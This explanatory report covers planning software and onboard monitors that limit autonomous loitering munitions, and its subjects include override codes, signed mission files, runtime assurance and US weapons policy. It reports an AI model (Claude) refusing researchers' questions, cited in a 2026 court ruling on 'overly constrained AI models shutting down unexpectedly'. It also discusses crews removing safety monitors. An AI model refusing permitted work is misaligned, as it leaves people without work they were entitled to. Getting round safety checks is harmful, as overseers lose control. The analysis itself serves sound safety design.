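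Headquarters can authorize an override over a voice radio with a code. The tool turns the refused plan into a short string of characters, which the planner reads to an officer at headquarters while describing the mission. The officer types the string into a matching program, which uses a secret key to calculate a reply code, and the tool at the launcher accepts only that code. If anyone edits the plan afterwards, for example to widen the search area, the string changes and the code stops working. The code proves that headquarters agreed to the plan, but it doesn't prove that anyone there understood it, because the officer depends on the planner's description.

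Expiry times on overrides take little effort to set, but they are easy to forget. A road that carried only tanks at noon may carry refugees by four o'clock, and a crew that finds an approved file still on the launcher will be tempted to use it.

The most useful condition to attach to an override is probably a narrower mission, because it reduces the harm without requiring anyone to predict how the recogniser will behave. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, listened for hostile submarines from deep water and released a torpedo at them without human approval. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, rates the risk of a mistaken attack by CAPTOR as extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew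 where the minefields were. A land army can't find ground that empty, but it can cut the search area from nine square kilometres to one square kilometre of open track.

Recording an override does not hinder the launch, but it can change how people behave beforehand. An officer who expects an override to damage his career may enter "dry" for wet ground instead. The army can reduce that temptation by using the records to plan tests. Thirty overrides for wet ground in a month, for example, are a good reason to test the weapon on wet ground. The overridden missions are weak evidence about the recogniser. Even if ten such missions were all confirmed to have hit the right kind of vehicle, the earlier formula would show only that the error rate was below 26 percent.

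The army also has to decide whether the terms should depend on the reason for the refusal. A commander can judge the risk better when tests have measured the recogniser's error rate, even a high one, than when conditions are untested. If the tool shows that the invented munition mistakes 19 percent of tractors for armour at a viewing angle of 20 degrees, and scouts can see that the search area has no tractors, he can judge the risk fairly well. He cannot do the same for snow, because the tool has no error rate for it. There is a case, then, for letting a local commander override a refusal based on a measured weakness when the area is small and under observation, and requiring a higher authority for untested conditions.

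### Ten minutes without a data link

Jamming has cut a company's data link and its long-range radio. At minute 0, scouts with short-range radios report eight armoured vehicles on a farm track, heading for a wood six kilometres away at 15 km/h. The vehicles will reach the trees in 24 minutes. The hypothetical munition takes two minutes to launch and six to arrive, so if the company decides by minute 10, the munition has six minutes to find the vehicles before they reach the trees.

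The planner draws a search area of three kilometres by three and a time window of half an hour. At minute 2 the tool refuses the plan because the last weather report before the link failed recorded heavy rain overnight, and the testers flew only over dry ground. That report is also four hours old, so the tool marks low cloud as undetermined. It would normally refer the plan to a meteorologist, but nobody can reach one.

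The company could ask brigade for a code by relaying messages through a neighbouring unit, but the answer would take nine minutes and arrive at minute 11, one minute too late.

The brigade expected jamming, so that morning it gave the company two override codes, valid until 18:00 and only for wet ground. Because nobody could know the plan in advance, each code worked only if the search area was at most two square kilometres, no building stood within 500 metres of it, the time window was at most 15 minutes, and a second officer agreed.

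| Minute | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 | The tool refuses the plan and lists wet ground and unknown cloud |
| 4 | The planner cuts the area to a strip along the track, 2.5 kilometres by 400 metres, and the window to ten minutes |
| 5 | The crew of an observation drone report clear air up to 1,000 metres, and the planner enters this with the time and their names |
| 6 | The deputy commander reads the refusal and asks about tractors, and the scouts report none near the track |
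| 7 | The commander types his reason and a code, and the tool produces the file |

They finish with three minutes to spare. Most of the gain in safety comes from the step at minute 4. Suppose farmland in the district has three tractors per square kilometre, and wet ground raises the recogniser's error rate from one tractor in twenty to one in five. The draft plan covers an area with 27 tractors, so searching all of it would produce about five false reports. The strip would contain three tractors on average and produce 0.6 false reports, and the scouts' report makes even that unlikely.

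One weakness of the codes is that the brigade approved a kind of mission that morning without seeing this one. The company also has only two codes. If it has used both by noon, it can't stop the next column. If one is left near 18:00, someone may use it on a poor target simply because the code is about to expire.

If the brigade had issued no codes, the army's rules would have to say whether the two officers could override the refusal on their own authority. If the rules forbade it, the commander could still shell the track with unguided artillery, which needs no mission file. It would make more sense to let the two officers approve the narrow strip and report the override when the link returns, but to allow no override for any area with houses in it.

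### Responsibility for an overridden mission

Some officers will object to the refusal itself, because commanders answer for the result of a battle and so must be free to accept risks. They will say that a lock gives part of that choice to engineers who set a limit a year earlier and won't be present when the infantry is overrun. Two American authors make points that support this objection, though neither discusses planning software that refuses missions. Hall, in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes the safety reviews that a weapon must go through and concludes that "commanders and operators will exercise appropriate human judgment" over its use. Work points out that US policy does not require a person to be able to step in during every stage of an attack. That leaves much of the human judgement to the moment of activation, which is when a hard refusal interferes with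 it.

Work's history also includes a much broader refusal. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was an American loitering munition that could fly about 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it because the department's leaders worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially as the search area or mission length grew. CNAS adds that a data link could have solved the problem, but at extra cost and with new weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Because LOCAAS was never fielded, no commander could choose to accept the risk. A planning tool that refused large areas and long searches, with an override at a suitably high level, might have given those leaders a reason to field LOCAAS for smaller, shorter searches.

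The case for a recorded override starts from a different worry, that without one nobody clearly makes the decision, as in the January story. To override a refusal, the commander must accept a gap in the evidence under his own name, much as Arkin's responsibility advisor requires for a mission's rules. A commander who has read that no test covered snow and typed his name below that sentence can't later say he thought the weapon was ready for winter.

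The captain in the dugout may still have had little real choice. CNAS blames the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board, on the mental overload of commanders handling several threats at once. A name typed in those conditions is weak evidence of a considered decision. It may also draw all the blame to the captain, while the official who cancelled the winter tests to save money goes unnoticed. To be fair to the captain, the record should include who decided not to test over snow and whether headquarters had offered him a faster way to ask.

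The two positions conflict less than they seem to if the override works in time, because engineers then supply the evidence and the commander decides what to do about it. If the only valid override code takes 25 minutes to arrive and the target is gone in ten, the engineers have in effect made the decision, even if the rules assign it to the commander.

### Limits imposed by suppliers

A company that sells software to an army can also restrict its use, in which case a commander may have nobody in his own army to ask for an override. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went to court over such restrictions.

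The Department of War wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He objected to the weapons largely on grounds of reliability. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

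Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two lawsuits. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

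Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence for that fear. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would break its terms of use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), but held that this law depends on what a supplier does and not on its motives. Judge Karen Henderson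 dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

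The dispute concerns a general-purpose language model, which is very different from a recogniser with two target classes, but neither side's standard would be enough for a mission planner. "Any lawful use" doesn't address reliability, since an attack on a tank can be lawful in snowy conditions in which the recogniser has never been tested. Amodei's statement addresses reliability but gives no error rate or list of conditions, so an army could not run tests to show that the limit no longer applied. With a validity envelope, both sides could see what evidence was missing.

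Katsas's worry about unexpected shutdowns is a good reason to put refusals in the planning software. The software refuses before launch, while the commander still has time to choose another weapon, and it prints the reason. The army can also read the rule behind the refusal and lift it. It has no similar way to lift a refusal that a company has trained into a model, and users may not discover that refusal until they make a request that triggers it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the court still gave weight to the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates.

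An army that buys a recogniser can deal with much of this in the contract. The supplier knows which images it trained on and should propose limits, but it has reasons to set them too tight, to avoid blame, or too loose, to make a sale. The army should keep the envelope file, hold the keys for overrides, and approve each software update before it reaches a launcher. Some limits would remain outside the army's control. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts allow no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. A commander can't lift such a ban with an override code, so the army has to negotiate it or find another supplier before it builds a weapon around the product.

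## Carrying the limits onto the weapon

A planning tool accepts a mission for a particular place and time, but crews often launch late. In the August example, the search had to end at 18:00 because the sun would then be too low. If shelling holds up the crew and the munition arrives at 18:10, then unless something on board checks the time, it will search in light that the tool ruled out. Someone could also widen the search area after the tool has accepted the plan, or load the file into a munition with a different recogniser. To keep the limits in force, the weapon has to detect such changes and check the conditions again in flight.

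### Signed mission files

A digital signature lets the munition detect changes to a mission file. The planning tool calculates a digest of the file, a number that changes if anyone alters even one character, and uses a secret key to turn the digest into a signature. The munition holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The munition recalculates the digest and rejects the file if the signature doesn't match.

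A checksum is a weaker check. *CASS Operational Release Comparison*, by Cherry and Russett, describes safety software for space launchers that validates its mission data with a 16-bit checksum and a format check. A random error gets past a 16-bit checksum about once in 65,536 times, so the checksum protects well against errors caused by a faulty cable. But anyone who edits the file can calculate a new checksum, so a correct one doesn't show who wrote the file.

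The signed file should also contain a digest of the recogniser, because the validity envelope may not hold after retraining. Before launch, the munition calculates the digest of the recogniser it is carrying and compares it with the one in the file. If someone has installed a new version since the file was signed, the two digests will differ, and the crew has to get a new file based on that version's tests.

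The file needs two expiry times, one for the launch and one for the search. The August plan was valid only if the forecast was less than three hours old at launch. With a forecast from 14:30, a munition launched at 17:40 could still reach the valley before 18:00, but the forecast would be ten minutes too old. If the launcher sets the clock correctly, the munition can enforce both times without satellite navigation, since an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day. Richard and colleagues suggest a broader use of expiry for AI agents in command staffs. Where testing can't remove an uncertainty, they would define the conditions under which the approval lapses and make somebody responsible for it.

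An override has to be in the signed file too. If a commander has accepted the risk of wet ground but the file still limits the munition to dry ground, the munition will abandon the mission he authorised if it detects wet ground.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the tool signed it, but the file may already have been wrong. For example, signing the January mission file would not have added the viewing-angle limit it lacked.

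### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a simple, separately verified monitor on the weapon that can stop or redirect the complex software. Livermore and Leonard describe an "advanced controller" that nobody can fully verify and a simpler "recovery controller" that takes over if something goes wrong. On the invented munition, this would take three steps:

1. Monitor. Several times a second, a small program reads the munition's position, height, time and remaining battery, and the target class that the recogniser reports.
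2. Decision rule. The program compares these readings with the limits in the signed file. It also predicts whether the munition is about to break a limit, because an aircraft needs room to turn.
3. Fallback action. If a limit no longer holds, or soon won't, the program blocks the attack, changes the route or ends the search.

The prediction in the second step is simple for a boundary on a map. When the munition flies at 30 metres a second and banks at 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 92 metres. If it is flying straight at the edge of the search area, it must start to turn at least that far from the edge, plus a margin for wind and navigation error.

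The monitor can sometimes correct a command instead of taking over completely. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes filters, which let safe commands through and modify unsafe ones, from switches, which hand control to a backup. A filter suits the edge of the search area, because the munition can turn back and keep searching. When the sun is too low, the monitor needs a switch, because changing course won't help.

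*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar idea, called a "shield", to the waypoints that a ground station sends to a drone's autopilot. The shield corrects a waypoint as soon as a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. It covers mistakes by both the software and the human operator, who may overlook a safety rule when tired or overloaded. An underwater vehicle in *Morpheus* (2022) has a separate mission manager that gives the autonomous software control for a period the operator sets before launch. When that period is over, the manager ends the mission. An 18:00 limit on a munition should work the same way.

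The Department of Defense's guidebook presents runtime assurance mainly as a testing aid. Testers can try riskier behaviour if a trusted program will recover the aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has done this with a Learjet and a modified F-16, according to Livermore and Leonard. Protective software kept both aircraft in controlled flight while experimental software flew them. The guidebook adds that monitoring can continue after a system enters service, but that this requires extra computing and adds software to verify.

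It also calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge". For a recogniser, the monitor has to use the validity envelope, including any gaps the tests left in it. A verified monitor will reliably enforce a limit of 35 degrees even if the correct limit was 41.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor lacks data. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for the system that pulls fighters up before they hit the ground. That system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. This makes sense with a pilot on board, but an unsupervised munition needs the opposite default. If it can no longer determine its height or position, it should not attack. An enemy could then prevent attacks by jamming its navigation. An army might accept that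 risk near a town but resent it over open sea.

### Conditions that a munition can measure

A munition can check some conditions much better than a planner can forecast them, while others remain as uncertain as they were before launch.

| Condition | What the munition can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time and height of the sun | Clock and position | A wrong clock setting, or hills that shade the ground |
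| Search area | Satellite navigation, or pictures of the terrain | Jamming, or ground that no longer looks like the pictures |
| Viewing angle | Height above the ground and direction of the camera | Errors in the terrain map |
| Low cloud and fog | Contrast in the camera image | Plain ground can also have little contrast |
| Snow or wet ground | Camera image and air temperature | Software that identifies the ground needs tests of its own |
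| Nets | Almost nothing | A well-hidden vehicle looks like its surroundings |

The viewing angle shows why a second check is useful. The August plan set the munition to ignore vehicles more than 1,150 metres ahead, which keeps the angle at 41 degrees or more from a height of 1,000 metres. If the ground in one corner of the valley is 150 metres higher, the munition is only 850 metres above it, and the angle at 1,150 metres drops to about 36 degrees. A monitor that calculates the angle from the actual height would reduce the distance to about 980 metres to keep the angle at 41 degrees.

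Even a cheap sensor can reveal that a plan rests on a wrong assumption. A thermometer can't detect snow on the ground, but a reading of −5 °C would be a good reason to abandon a mission planned for dry summer fields.

Measuring the weather on arrival could also reduce false refusals. In the earlier example of 200 plans, the tool flagged 24 because of forecasts, and 18 of those were sound. If the munition could reliably detect bad weather over the valley, the army could launch all 24 and keep the 18 sound missions, wasting only the six munitions that broke off. Those six would still have to come down somewhere, and a sensor that missed bad weather would let some of them attack in untested conditions.

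### Detecting unfamiliar images

A monitor can only check limits that somebody thought to write down. To catch other problems, engineers can add a detector that flags images unlike those the recogniser was trained on. One common method compares the list of numbers that a neural network calculates from each new image with the lists from the training images. The detector flags the new image if even the closest list differs too much.

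The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends detecting anomalies, possibly with machine learning, but gives no figures for how often this works. An army would need to know, for its own recogniser, what share of unfamiliar images the detector catches and what share of familiar ones it flags by mistake. Detectors are generally better at catching images that are nothing like the training set than ones that differ slightly. If the recogniser was trained on farmland, the detector would easily flag an image of the sea but might miss a tractor with snow on its roof.

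Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar images. At ten images a second, a half-hour search produces 18,000 images and about 900 false alarms, so the munition can't abandon its mission at the first alarm. Engineers could require ten alarms in 20 consecutive images. If the images were independent, this rule would almost never miss an unfamiliar vehicle or raise a false alarm. But images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a detector that misses a snowy tractor in one will probably miss it in the next, so two seconds of video provide much less evidence than 20 independent images would.

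Even a detector that catches 80 percent of mistakes can leave a high risk of a wrongful attack, because one miss is enough to cause one. If the recogniser would mistake eight snow-covered tractors for armour, and the detector has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each mistake, the chance that it catches all eight is only 17 percent. A stricter detector would stop more wrongful attacks, but it would also reject more real targets, including tanks with new cages on their turrets.

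Testing the detector is difficult because testers have to show it unfamiliar images. Once they have collected pictures of snowy tractors, they can test the recogniser on them directly and add the result to the envelope. The detector is most useful in conditions nobody anticipated, and no test shows how well it works in those. It is better treated as a backup to the limits in the file, and the absence of a warning shouldn't count as evidence that an untested condition is safe.

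### Fallbacks for an aircraft that cannot land

The safest first response is nearly always not to attack. If only one vehicle looks doubtful, the munition can ignore it and keep searching. If the whole scene is outside the limits, the munition should end the search, but it will still be carrying a warhead while its battery runs down.

A small unarmed drone can switch off its motors to avoid leaving its permitted airspace. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) describes one that makes short free falls to produce near-weightlessness. Its designers defined a "critical volume" from which the drone would fall without leaving the permitted airspace. A safety system cuts the power if the drone strays out of this volume. A munition would need much more room. An object travelling at 30 metres a second at a height of 1,000 metres would land about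 430 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. A munition with wings might glide for several kilometres unless its controls forced it down.

A planner can instead choose a disposal point, such as an empty quarry, and include it in the signed file. The monitor must then end the search while the munition can still get there:

flight time left ≥ distance to the disposal point ÷ (airspeed − headwind) + reserve

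A munition flying at 30 metres a second takes 200 seconds to reach a quarry six kilometres away in still air, and 300 seconds against a headwind of 10 metres a second. To keep a one-minute reserve in that headwind, it must leave for the quarry with six minutes of battery remaining. On a short mission, those six minutes could use up much of the search time.

The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. A munition that ends its search because it has lost track of its position can't navigate accurately to a disposal area such as a quarry. It could estimate its position from its own movements, but if the error grows by two metres every second, the estimate will be 600 metres out after five minutes. The planner should choose a disposal area wide enough to allow for this error, or a second one closer to the search area.

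She also has to choose between an explosion, which could kill anyone in the quarry, and an unarmed crash, which leaves explosives on the ground. Keeping the warhead unarmed until the monitor accepts a target would allow both options. Neither is safe over a densely populated area, so a planner who can't find a disposal area within reach has a good reason not to launch.

### Flight termination on space launchers

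Space launchers already carry approved rules on board and enforce them without a person. A rocket that strays towards a town must be destroyed or shut down, and traditionally an officer on the ground did this by radio. An autonomous flight termination system is a separate unit on the rocket that makes the decision itself, using rules that staff load for each mission. Slides on the website of UNOOSA, the UN's space office, describe redundant processors that use satellite navigation and motion sensors, with software that the US government developed and owns.

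The software that Cherry and Russett describe continually predicts where the rocket would land if its engines stopped, ignoring air resistance. Over flat ground, for a rocket with forward speed u, upward speed w and height h, the distance is:

distance = u × (w + √(w² + 2gh)) ÷ g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket ten kilometres up, moving forward at 300 metres a second and upward at 400, would land about 30 kilometres ahead. If the rules forbid landing there, the system can act before the rocket gets any closer. One class of rules controls the command to terminate the flight, and another controls a setting that disables the system.

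Removing the officer saves three to five seconds, according to the UNOOSA slides. If the predicted landing point is moving at a kilometre a second, the rocket can safely come three to five kilometres closer to a boundary. NASA flew an early version on a small research rocket in New Mexico in April 2006, using two independently programmed processors, each with its own mission rules. People still decide whether to launch, after confirming that the right rules are loaded, the range is clear and the weather is acceptable.

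A loitering munition could use the same division of work, with a separate unit, rules for each mission and people who approve those rules before launch. Its rules would be harder to make complete. A launcher's rules concern where the rocket is and where it would fall, so they don't depend on a recogniser. Destroying the rocket is also usually a safe fallback, because staff clear people and ships out of the danger area before a launch. Nobody clears the area for a munition flying over a farming valley, so destroying it there may not be safe.

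### A mission plan enforced by hardware

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a legal and technical system for AI agents called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Most of the paper concerns companies and governments, but one part describes how to turn a military mission plan into rules that hardware on the vehicle enforces. The planner writes an ordinary operation order and adds programmable clauses. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. An officer's approval of the plan also puts the clauses into force and records who set the limits.

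Their example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional mountain exercise. Four of its clauses run on dedicated hardware in the drone, and two on a remote system. The hardware tests each manoeuvre against its clauses and blocks any that violates them, even when the radio link is down. When the link returns, the drone sends a record of these decisions, and the remote system checks it against the other two clauses. An order to cancel the mission also has to wait for the link, but the drone's authority lapses at the plan's limits even without one.

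For armed systems, Blycha and colleagues suggest clauses that fix the area, period and target classes, and suggest requiring both a commander and a legal officer to approve certain kinds of attack. They also suggest withdrawing a system's authority if its model is changed without permission. But they leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and say that people would still judge whether an attack is lawful.

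The proposal is an example of what Richard and colleagues call executable constraints, which are limits that a machine can apply while it operates. Such limits have the same weakness as Arkin's ethical governor when they depend on a recogniser that may be wrong. Blycha and colleagues accept that clauses don't restrict anything their drafters left out. Refusing a manoeuvre is also only part of a fallback, because an aircraft in the air still has to do something else.

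No published evidence yet shows that the system reduces harm, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. They are using a supercomputer to run simulations that compare AI agents with and without the system, and will report the results separately. They also say that a full threat analysis must still cover how the enforcement hardware behaves when it can't reach the remote system. A loitering munition under jamming would normally be unable to reach it.

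### Captured, modified and field-built weapons

An enemy can learn from captured files which conditions the recogniser can't handle. Encryption, which the Zaporizhzhia drones lacked, would help, but an army should expect the enemy to read some of its files eventually.

An army can limit what a captured munition reveals by loading only what each mission needs. "Stop searching at 18:00" reveals less than "the sun must be at least 10 degrees high", and it works just as well on that day. But the munition can't calculate a new stopping time if the plan changes, so the crew must get another file. Some limits, such as the minimum viewing angle, must be loaded in full because the munition applies them to each vehicle it sees. Blycha and colleagues propose cancelling a captured device's credentials so that other systems stop trusting it. This would prevent some misuse, but the enemy would still have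 the information stored on the device.

Soldiers can also modify their own drones, and a crew that has lost several good missions to false alarms may remove the monitor. The planning tool could refuse to produce a file for a munition whose monitor doesn't identify itself correctly. A crew that removed the monitor would then also lose the army's maps, target classes and no-attack zones. That gives them a reason to keep it, though fixing the false alarms would probably give them a stronger one.

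Weapons that soldiers build near the front may not pass through any central planning tool. The parts are easy to get. Scaleout's winter test, for example, used a small recognition network and a hobbyist computer. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their proposal, whose effect is largely limited to registered systems.

An army could give its workshops a finished module containing the recogniser, the camera the testers used with it, the monitor and the public key. Builders would have a reason to use the module if it recognised targets better than anything they could download. The module's limits on height and speed would still need checking on each new airframe, since a workshop might mount it on a drone that vibrates more or flies twice as fast as the one the testers used.

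## What military policy and international law ask of planning tools

An army could build every check described so far, but no public rule clearly requires it to. Policies on autonomous weapons mostly cover how people should use them and leave open whether software should enforce the limits. The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, also calls for the weapon itself to stop when it can no longer do what its commander intended, but it doesn't require anyone to compare a mission with test results before launch.

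### The commander's time and area

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't keep to these limits must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. A munition without a radio link can't receive that input, so it has to end the attack.

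This clause requires technical enforcement, but only of what the commander intended. In the January story, the planner intended to attack armour in that valley during that time window, and nobody had specified any intention about snow or viewing angles. The munition would have searched the right valley at the right time, so it would arguably have complied with the clause until it hit a tractor. Hitting the tractor would be an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

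A planning tool could close this gap by writing the tested limits into the plan. When the commander approved the plan, a minimum viewing angle of 41 degrees would become one of his own constraints, and the directive would then require the weapon to comply with it.

The directive also places a duty closer to the validity envelope on the heads of US combatant commands, who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations. They must use autonomous weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification" and operator training. Launching a weapon over snow is hard to reconcile with tests flown only in summer. But the wording doesn't make clear whether a use is inconsistent with the testing if nobody tested it, or only if the weapon did badly when tested for it.

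This duty falls on people, and the directive doesn't mention software that would help them meet it. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who similarly told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a sensible view of who is accountable for a strike, and it is compatible with software that rejects a plan, since a commander who can override the rejection remains accountable.

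### Testing and operator screens

The directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and more tests whenever engineers change the software. It also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for further testing. The directive gives no error rate, but it has an under secretary oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A planning tool needs those thresholds because it can't check whether a recogniser is good enough over wet ground without them.

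Under a definition at the back of the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out missions, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". An officer could cite that line when complaining about false refusals, for example if the planning tool had blocked 18 sound missions.

The directive's requirements for operator screens are general. To let operators make informed decisions about targets, a screen must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements fit an operator who is still connected to the weapon better than a planner who is about to lose contact with it. For a munition without a radio link, the planning screen is the last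 one anyone sees, so the need for informed decisions is a good argument for showing test coverage there. An advisory warning would be enough for that, so this part of the directive is not a reason for the software to refuse a plan rather than warn about it.

Monitoring after a weapon enters service may be the weakest part in practice. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not against Directive 3000.09, and some projects were at an early stage. But a planning tool depends on such monitoring, because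 it will keep enforcing an outdated envelope until somebody notices that conditions have changed, for example that tanks now have cages.

### When a weapon needs a fresh approval

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if it differs "substantially" in any of five respects and falls outside what the officials approved. To detect such a difference, a planning tool would need the approval in machine-readable form.

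| What may differ | What the tool could compare | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The recogniser's digest with that of the approved version | Whether retraining has changed its behaviour substantially |
| Missions | The type of mission with the approved types | Whether a new tactic amounts to a new type |
| Environment | Ground, season and weather in the plan with an approved list | Whether farmland under snow is a new environment |
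| Targets | Classes in the mission file with the approved classes | Whether a class still covers the same objects after retraining |
| Enemy countermeasures | Intelligence reports with those the officials expected | Whether a new kind of camouflage is common enough to matter |

No program can calculate what counts as "substantially", but it can report each difference and refer the plan to someone who knows what the officials had in mind. The tool should also keep the approval separate from the validity envelope, because officials might approve a munition for "temperate farmland" based only on summer test flights. The January mission would then pass a check against the approval but fail a check against the tested conditions.

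Software may soon change during a flight. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes an April demonstration in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed switched among three companies' autonomy programs in the air. An armed aircraft that did the same would need a valid approval for each program it might switch to, and the planning tool would have to check every approval before take-off.

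The rule on fresh approvals applies to changed weapons, and nobody had changed the munition in January. One launch over snow looks more like a breach of the commander's duty to use weapons as tested. But if a brigade flies 40 such missions in a month, snow has effectively become part of the intended environment. A tool that checks each plan separately would not detect this. It would need a shared log that counts missions by terrain and season, and a threshold at which it alerts the office that grants approvals.

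Enlarging the search area can also make a weapon lose its exemption from senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which can include homing missiles that lock on after launch. These missiles qualify only if procedures make it likely that the seeker will have only the operator's chosen targets in its field of view when it switches on. The operator can choose a particular formation of tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank.

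If scouts watching 500 metres of road see only six tanks, a missile whose seeker switches on over that stretch can find only those six. If the planner widens the area to nine square kilometres of farmland with three tractors per square kilometre, the same missile may also find 27 tractors and any tanks the scouts never saw, and it would then have to select among targets. The planning tool could detect this by calculating the ground the seeker will cover and comparing it with the ground under observation. It could then refer the plan for review if the missile is not approved as an autonomous weapon.

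The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. This power doesn't cover the section on testing or the duty to use weapons as tested, so a waiver recorded in the planning tool should not switch off the check against the tested operating conditions.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of a change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's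 *Defense Primer*, but the change might not become public at once.

The new text could make the requirements stricter or looser. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum, the White House promises both faster adoption and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a quick rewrite and asked what would offset those risks if the rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

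NSPM-11 also requires contracts to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable it or degrade it, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. A planning tool would probably break that rule if only the contractor could lift its refusals, but it should not if its limits and override codes belong to the army.

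A September memorandum on counter-drone weapons may show how the department will treat repeat approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo also tells officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Planning software suits conditional approvals because it can apply the condition to every mission. A condition written only in the approval letter can be lost before launch, as the limit on viewing angle was in the January story.

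In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the directive's review process into statute, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Its provisions largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026). Weapons would need a method of intervention or termination and would have to record how they selected targets. The department would maintain a store of data on failures and near misses. A munition without a radio link could meet the first requirement only if a built-in stopping time counts as termination. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

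### Stating what a system must never do

Most military requirements describe what a system must do, such as find nine in ten armoured vehicles. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that programmes also need "negative requirements", which state what a system must not do under any conditions. They find that US acquisition has no structured method for writing, managing and testing these requirements.

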